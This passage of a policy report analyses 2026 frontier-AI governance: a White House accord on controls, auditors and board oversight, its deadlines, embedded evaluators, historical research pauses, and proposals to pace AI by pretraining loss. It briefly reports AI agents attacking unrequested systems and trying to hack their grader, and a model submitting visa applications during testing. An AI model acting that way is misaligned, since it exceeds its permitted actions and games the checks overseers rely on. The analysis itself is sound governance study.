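Large companies already handle financial risk in much this way, with controls in each department, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Directors therefore know how to set up such a system, which probably made the agreement easier to sign. The agreement also improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no monitoring mechanism, because someone outside the company now has to examine the controls and a named group of directors has to hear the result. Written warnings to directors carry some legal weight, because shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious wrongdoing.

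The accord contains no penalties, names no enforcer and gives nobody the power to stop a release. If a signatory cut six of its 20 tests, the checking team could notice, the auditor could confirm it and both could tell the board committee. The directors would then decide whether to run the missing tests and whether the engineers could keep using the model in the meantime. If the directors accepted the chief executive's explanation, the matter could end there, because none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government.

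Much therefore depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board, so although a committee of outside directors can embarrass him, he can replace its members.

The accord is also weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitment, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model above their own risk thresholds. The accord's signatories promised only to run a process, with no thresholds, so a company could run it faithfully and still release a model that would break the Seoul commitment.

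The six signatories include most of the American companies at the frontier but no foreign developers. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier rounds and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign this accord. A signatory that slowed down to satisfy an auditor would therefore still have rivals with no such obligation.

All of this was deliberate. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, writes that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The signatories, however,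 wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry them out in any case.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no dates, and the government body that now follows up on it, the "Super Intelligence Force", came later. Trump announced it on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission might treat a company's false claim to have an independent auditor as deception, although the accord does not commit it to bring a case.

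Within days, an incident prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force adopted its charter mid-month, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord provides no penalty to back this warning.

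The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as given in the White House statement, which names SpaceX where the accord named xAI.

| Layer of the accord | Next step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Publish a plan and schedule for building them | End of December 2026 |
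| Internal controls | Adopt minimum standards for them | End of January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Set it up | End of December 2026 |
| External auditor | Engage one | End of December 2026 |
| Board committee | Try to meet and check compliance with the accord | End of January 2027 |

Dates make the promises much easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be news. Companies have tended to keep promises like these, such as publishing a document by a certain day, better than promises that require them to give something up.

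The order of the dates is odd, though, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess. Audit reports have no deadline, so the board committees may hold their first meetings before any auditor has completed any work. The directors would then be reviewing compliance mainly on the word of management. The board commitment is also the softest of the five, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

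The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work. The December statement describes someone who will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves, a larger and more useful task. An auditor who only checks controls could confirm that a company ran its 14 tests properly, while one who monitors model safety might run the other six.

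Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalties for missing a date. Semafor, quoted by Political Wire in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), also calls the accord nonbinding. The companies can still lose the administration's goodwill, which matters a lot to firms that sell to the government and want it to override state laws. But the loss of goodwill is an unreliable sanction, because an administration can withhold goodwill for reasons unrelated to safety, as Anthropic found when it refused the Defense Department's terms.

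### Evaluators with desks

Hired auditors visit, ask for documents and leave. Anthropic has committed to going further by admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to follow. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could later narrow or end the access. The deadlines agreed in December cover internal teams, auditors, controls and boards, but not embedded evaluators.

Continuing access should help most with problems that do not appear in a finished document. An evaluator who reads staff's internal messages can notice that a worrying result disappeared between the first draft of a safety report and the last. She can see how the company uses a model internally months before release, a period outside auditors may miss. She can also learn which questions to ask, which is hard for anyone who spends two weeks with a company and relies on it to explain its systems.

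Amodei modeled this on bank supervision. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve work full-time on the largest banks, often in offices on the bank's premises. They have a legal right to see the bank's books and can demand that managers fix a problem. Their agencies can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its officers. The comptroller's office gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank can't choose its examiners, set their salaries or dismiss them.

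Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret, and a bank may not publish them without permission. Bank supervision therefore depends very little on public embarrassment. Examiners can keep their findings confidential because their agency can act on them. An evaluator inside an AI company has no such agency, so a confidentiality agreement would take away her only means of putting pressure on the company, which is to make her findings public.

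Even with legal powers, bank supervisors have a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London. The New York Times reported at the time that roughly 110 examiners worked inside the bank, none of them in the unit that made the trades. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. In its own review the following month, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the ones they found.

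These failures had different causes. At JPMorgan, the examiners were in the wrong part of the company. An AI developer could repeat this failure by seating evaluators with the safety team and giving them no access to the people training the next model. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had seen many of the problems, so more access would not have helped.

People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see things as the staff do. A 2009 review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a Columbia professor, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Regulators rotate lead examiners partly to prevent such deference. The risk would be greater for AI evaluators, because the companies they watch can offer them several times their salary, as Karpf pointed out.

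An agreement on embedded evaluators could deal with some of these risks in advance. It could let an outside body choose the evaluators, give them access to training and internal use as well as to finished models, and bar them from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards. It could also name a public authority that they may warn without the company's consent, and prevent the company from ending the arrangement early. Without the last two terms, an evaluator who saw the manager cut the six tests could do little more than complain to the manager's boss, as an internal auditor could.

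### Auditors without common standards

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. AI auditors have no such outside rules. Under the accord, they assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If one developer sets itself a minimum of 20 hacking tests and another sets itself a minimum of five, both can get a clean report, and the second will spend less on testing.

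Common standards would also have to cover how auditors test models. Suppose two auditors examine the same model. One gives it an hour on each hacking task with basic tools, and it fails them all. The other gives it a week and better software, and it succeeds at a third of them. Both report their results accurately, but a reader told only that the model "passed an independent audit" can't tell how thoroughly it was tested.

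A company that can choose between these auditors has an obvious reason to hire the first. The other half of the objection is that auditors depend on their clients for money. An auditor who finds too much may lose the next contract, and other companies hear about it.

Good experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under this system systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group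 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so their separate effects can't be identified. It also concerned a quantity that a second person can remeasure with the same equipment, whereas an AI evaluation is harder to repeat because its results depend on the tools, the time and the model version. Still, the auditors in Gujarat came from the same profession in both groups, and much of their apparent incompetence disappeared when their clients stopped choosing and paying them.

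Firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in the objection about standards. A common standard would turn AI auditing into a regular business, and they would like to help write it. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, was advising directors on the accord by early November. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, and boards that do so may well need to buy help from a firm like EY. The objection is still sound, but the standard may end up rewarding what accounting firms are good at, such as checking that a procedure exists and that somebody signed it, over the rarer skill of getting a model to misbehave.

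There was a similar argument about financial auditing after Enron. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same clients, and made the directors' audit committee responsible for hiring them. The signatories of the accord could adopt the last measure immediately by letting their new board committees choose and pay the auditor. That would be better than letting the chief executive choose, though the client would still be paying the auditor.

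A stronger remedy would follow the Gujarat design. The companies would pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control would assign the auditors and set the fees. Auditors could publish their full conclusions except for details that would help an attacker, and somebody other than the company would decide which details to remove. The auditors would have to tell a public authority about any finding serious enough to delay a release. A second team would repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the researchers did with the smokestacks, so that lenient auditors would risk being caught.

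Random assignment would still draw auditors from a small, connected group, because few people can evaluate frontier models well and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. A detailed standard could also go out of date within months, and companies might train their models to pass it. The standard could instead set requirements that change slowly, such as how much access and time auditors get, what they must disclose about their methods, and who receives the report, and leave the choice of tests to the auditor. A company that skipped tests to save time would then not know whether the auditor planned to run them.

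## Earlier voluntary pauses in science and AI

An auditor can check whether a company ran its safety tests but can't make it wait. Waiting usually sets a company back more than testing does, because rivals can use the time. Scientists have still agreed to pause their work several times since 1974, and in 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to do the same.

### What counts as slowing down

People show restraint of pace when they could do something by a certain date but deliberately delay it, or never do it, because they think it is dangerous. A laboratory that stops because its grant ran out does not meet this definition.

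Some pauses cover only one kind of experiment, while others delay a release. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, from February to November 2019, but then built a far larger model and described it in May 2020. Slowing a whole field is harder, because the field moves as fast as the quickest group still working. If three laboratories would reach a result in 12, 14 and 20 months, and only the first pauses for six months, the second reaches it in month 14, so the pause delays the result by only two months. If the first two both pause, the result arrives in month 18, a delay of six months. The delay is shorter if they use the pause to plan and work faster afterwards.

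Judging whether a voluntary pause changed what people did requires a stated limit precise enough to show when someone has broken it, a record of what people did, and a reasoned estimate of what they would have done without the pause. The estimate is usually the weakest of the three, but some evidence can support it. For example, a scientist who gives up a funded project during a pause would probably have continued it otherwise.

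### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked only for careful thought about experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. Its request was much narrower than the halt to all recombinant DNA research that people often describe.

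The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause in recombinant DNA work the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries and some lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep deferring a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued rules for the laboratories it supported.

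The limit was clear and nobody is known to have broken it, although nobody was inspecting laboratories. Scientists had the technique and wanted to use it, so without the moratorium some would probably have done the deferred experiments within months. The moratorium therefore seems to have briefly delayed two types of experiment.

The moratorium did not slow the wider field much. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes already present in these early experiments. In 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers in San Francisco used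 a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and started again.

### The dispute over Asilomar

Admirers treat Asilomar as a model of responsibility. The scientists warned about their own work before it had hurt anyone, gave up experiments they wanted to do, and worked out precautions that let the research continue. NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as the feared accidents did not happen.

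Critics think the Asilomar conference helped scientists keep outsiders out of decisions about recombinant DNA research. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with the biohazards. That left out biological weapons, the genetic engineering of people, and whether the public wanted the technology. Scholars such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright have argued that treating the issue as a technical problem of containment made scientists the natural people to solve it. Senator Edward Kennedy similarly objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it.

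The historian Luis Campos also rejects the nostalgic version, but for a different reason. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) quotes him calling the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos, the participants began drafting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

If the moratorium was meant to prevent outside regulation, it nearly backfired. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and the following year Congress considered several bills to regulate the field. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said in a 1977 television interview that the moratorium had been right for its time, but that he did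 not know what he would do if he had to choose again.

The pause did happen, as its admirers say, and the critics' objection to who made the decision is also persuasive. Scientists knew far more than senators about whether a gut bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, but that expertise gave them no special right to decide what society should do with genetic engineering. The people who decided when the moratorium should end also had a conflict of interest, since most of them wanted to get back to work.

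### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread among ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory panel asked that key details stay unpublished. *Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt* (2012) reported that flu scientists agreed on 20 January 2012 to stop the work for two months.

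According to Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, the voluntary pause had a well-defined scope, covering any research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses more transmissible in mammals. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 scientists signed the letter that ended the pause on 23 January 2013. BioWorld reported that the signatories still asked colleagues not to resume in countries that had not yet settled the conditions for such work, which then included the United States.

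The signatories appear to have kept to the pause. Both teams had the viruses, the skill and plans for more experiments, so they would probably have continued without it. But they agreed to it only after finishing the experiments that had caused the alarm, and the details of those experiments were published in June 2012, halfway through the pause, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. The pause therefore delayed one line of follow-up work by about a year but did not keep the original findings from anyone who might misuse them.

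The researchers intended the pause to be temporary, giving them time to explain the work's benefits and governments time to review their rules. Kawaoka argued that stopping the research would not remove the danger because two of the mutations were already circulating in wild viruses. Fouchier thought the findings would improve surveillance.

Rules followed slowly. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind, and in 2017 it replaced that halt with case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the White House ordered a rewrite the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, published in July 2026, more than fourteen years after the voluntary pause, forbids federal funding for research that makes biological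 agents more dangerous in specified ways. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH calls it the first explicit prohibition.

### Editing heritable human genes, 2015 to 2018

CRISPR, a cheap method of editing genes, made it possible to alter human embryos in ways that children would inherit and pass on. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to create a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement that the use was appropriate. The committee sought to hold back only this use of the technology, and it supported laboratory research on embryos.

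The limit became less clear in 2017, when a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and no longer required broad social agreement.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The project met neither the 2015 standard nor the 2017 one, since there are established ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none made them public. The world learned of the project when a journalist found documents about the trial online. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974 and chaired the 2015 summit, called the episode a failure of self-regulation.

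A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 a change to China's criminal law made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

Many other laboratories could have done the same but, as far as anyone knows, none did. It is hard to say how much the 2015 statement contributed, because dozens of countries already prohibited such pregnancies and most doctors would have recoiled from an experiment on a healthy child. The statement may have reinforced an existing reluctance, but it could not stop a determined man with private money and access to a fertility clinic.

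### Mirror life, since 2024

Most large biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Predators and immune systems that recognise molecules by shape might fail to detect it, and it could then spread largely unchecked through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

Chemists pointed out this danger in 1992, but funders were still excited by the idea. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two grants worth nearly $4 million in total for work towards mirror cells, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. Some of the scientists involved then changed their minds. In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms should not be created without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that researchers who had led the effort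 to make mirror life, including recipients of the 2019 grants, helped write the accompanying technical report. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a similar appeal, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

Scientists widely agree that nobody should make a mirror organism, but they agree much less about which steps towards one should be off limits. Kate Adamala, who shared in one of the 2019 grants, would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs, and he thinks a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Others doubt the danger. Some immune systems recognise sugars of both orientations, for example, and nobody has tested how they would respond to a mirror microbe.

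Several funders in the United States have helped sustain the pause on mirror life by ruling out paying for attempts to create it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the earlier projects have been scaled back or abandoned. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), issued in July, counts the creation of mirror organisms as prohibited research, though only in a footnote. It covers federally funded work and acknowledges that stopping private research would need a statute. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the detailed guidance. NTI, an American non-governmental organisation, reports that it and a Chinese counterpart have jointly affirmed that mirror organisms "should never be created".

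Accounts differ on whether all work on mirror organisms has stopped. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus reported that no research group was known to be working on them. That month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both could be true, since a laboratory can announce a goal without working towards it, but the second account makes the agreement look less complete.

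The fact that nobody has made a mirror organism is weak evidence of restraint, because *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that doing so is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The abandoned projects are better evidence, because their researchers had money and a plan. Stopping was also easier because they gave up fairly little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, unlike mirror molecules, which may have commercial value as drugs and which laboratories continue to develop.

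### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

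No leading developer announced a pause. In May Google released PaLM 2 and said it was already training a more capable successor, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. On 25 September, three days after the six months would have ended, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. When Google launched Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had run. Google had therefore probably spent part of the six months training a model of the kind the letter asked companies not to train.

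OpenAI would probably have held off training GPT-5 even without the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training the model and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI had taken about seven months to move from training GPT-4 to releasing it, and its engineers were busy turning it into products.

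The letter's limit was also hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so other companies could not tell in advance which of their own models would be "more powerful". A limit on computing power would have been easier to check, but checking it would still have required access to the companies' records.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said the letter had more impact than he had expected. Over the following months, companies made their first commitments to the White House and governments arranged the Bletchley Park summit. But many people were pressing for action after ChatGPT's success, so the letter's contribution is hard to isolate. The companies' commitments concerned testing and disclosure, and none of them made anyone train a model more slowly.

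### Why some pauses held

| Case | Who had to hold back | Commercial stakes | Ease of detecting a breach | Funders' power | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Low at first, then high | Moderate, since scientists want to publish | High | Conditions on NIH funding, 1976 |
| H5N1 | About 40 leading scientists and their teams | Low | Moderate, since few laboratories can do the work | High | US funding limits from 2014 |
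| Heritable gene editing | Any team with CRISPR and a fertility clinic | Moderate | Low until a birth | Low for privately funded work | Chinese criminal ban, 2021 |
| Mirror life | A few specialist laboratories | Low for organisms, higher for drugs | Low | High for now | US funding ban, 2026 |
| Large AI models | A handful of companies | Very high | Low for a training run, high for a release | Investors mostly wanted speed | None that limits the pace of training |

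A small number of actors helps but isn't enough, since the AI letter failed to bring about a pause even though it involved about as few actors as the bird flu pause. The main difference seems to be money. The flu researchers depended on public grants, and Collins and Fauci, who ran the American agencies that funded them, publicly praised their pause. A scientist who broke it would have offended both colleagues and funders. In AI, the largest backers had invested in companies competing to develop the technology. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Google was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

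Looking back in 2008, Berg advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, warning that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Companies already dominated frontier AI by 2023, and they still did when the 2026 proposals to pace it appeared.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as low commercial stakes and powerful public funders tend to go together. The cases also differ in how much a single breach matters. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children, but the norm survived and governments tightened the law. If someone broke the agreement on mirror life and a hardy organism escaped, there might be no second chance to enforce it. AI falls between the two, depending on the model. A company that trains a somewhat larger system during a pause has broken a promise and may have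 harmed nobody, but it gives its competitors a reason to resume training too.

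## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. No leading developer announced a pause after the 2023 open letter asked for one.

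In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of that period about controlling stronger ones. Those models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that in 6 to 12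 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet.

The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way. Amodei's forecast about the internet is an extrapolation and is harder to assess. Outsiders can at least partly check his claim about acceleration, and the evaluator METR was already doing so inside Anthropic when he wrote.

### Three steps and five principles

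By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that somebody can verify its other promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
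3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei urged the industry and governments to take the other two, which cannot happen unless they act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and it would control the pace of frontier development more generally. The first three principles are mostly about making companies' work visible to others. The speed limits and pace controls would restrict that work, which goes well beyond anything in the commitments of 2023 and 2024. Amodei still rejects a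 halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The essay also describes actions Anthropic had taken on its own. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had delayed some training. Amodei calls these first steps that the company hopes to "formalize over time", so Anthropic can still reverse them. If the company delayed training because of the danger, the delay is rare evidence of a leading developer giving up time for safety. To confirm that motive, an evaluator would need to see the original schedule and the reasons for changing it.

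### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers train on, had objected to slowing down. Parekh reports that the US and Chinese governments declined to take up the call.

The White House then acted on monitoring but not on the pace of development. Six companies signed an accord on 29 September that requires controls and audits, and the administration later set dates for them. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together, the administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

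| Company | What its leader has said about pace | What the company has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Urged slower progress and a law with speed limits | Embedded evaluators; the accord's controls and audits |
| OpenAI | Supported the call; urged common limits | Embedded evaluators; the accord's controls and audits |
| xAI | Supported the call | The accord's controls and audits |
| Google | Supported the call | The accord's controls and audits |
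| Microsoft | Supported the call | Did not sign the accord |
| Nvidia | Objected to slowing down | The accord's controls and audits |

None of these promises requires a company to delay training or releasing a model. Huang opposed slowing down and Musk supported it, but their companies have taken on the same duties.

### A speed limit based on prediction

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that a promise to slow AI development requires a way to measure its speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers track their models' pretraining loss for this purpose.

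Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and practises predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Loss measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

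Suppose a text reads "the nurse brought the resident her" and the next word is "medicine". If the model gave "medicine" a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses this average as a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

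OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the losses in the table. The other two columns follow from these losses, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
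| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that does new mathematics therefore differ by ten percentage points. Nobody could have predicted the difference in their abilities from the numbers. Pachocki says he does not know what abilities will appear in the next range either, and that developers may not be testing for them.

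His remedy is a series of "common limits", which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. For each limit, developers would agree on a value, based on loss and other measurements, and on a concrete safety milestone that researchers must reach before any developer crosses the limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, since he expects those monitors to become less reliable. Once researchers had reached the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

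A limit at 0.70 would soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by METR staff of OpenAI's data on 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

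Loss has advantages as a measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has kept working while models have made many benchmarks obsolete. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives early warning. And because loss is a number, it leaves less room for argument than the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

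Comparing companies by loss is difficult because loss is an average per token, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. The average is 1.0 if the company cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, but 0.8 if it cuts it into 1,625. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this distortion, provided everyone used the same test text.

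### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes the three drawbacks.

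Loss does not measure what a model gains in the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz finds that the loss of OpenAI's models also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

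Companies could also easily inflate their models' loss, making the models look less capable than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example in which a developer trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was meant to raise the loss.

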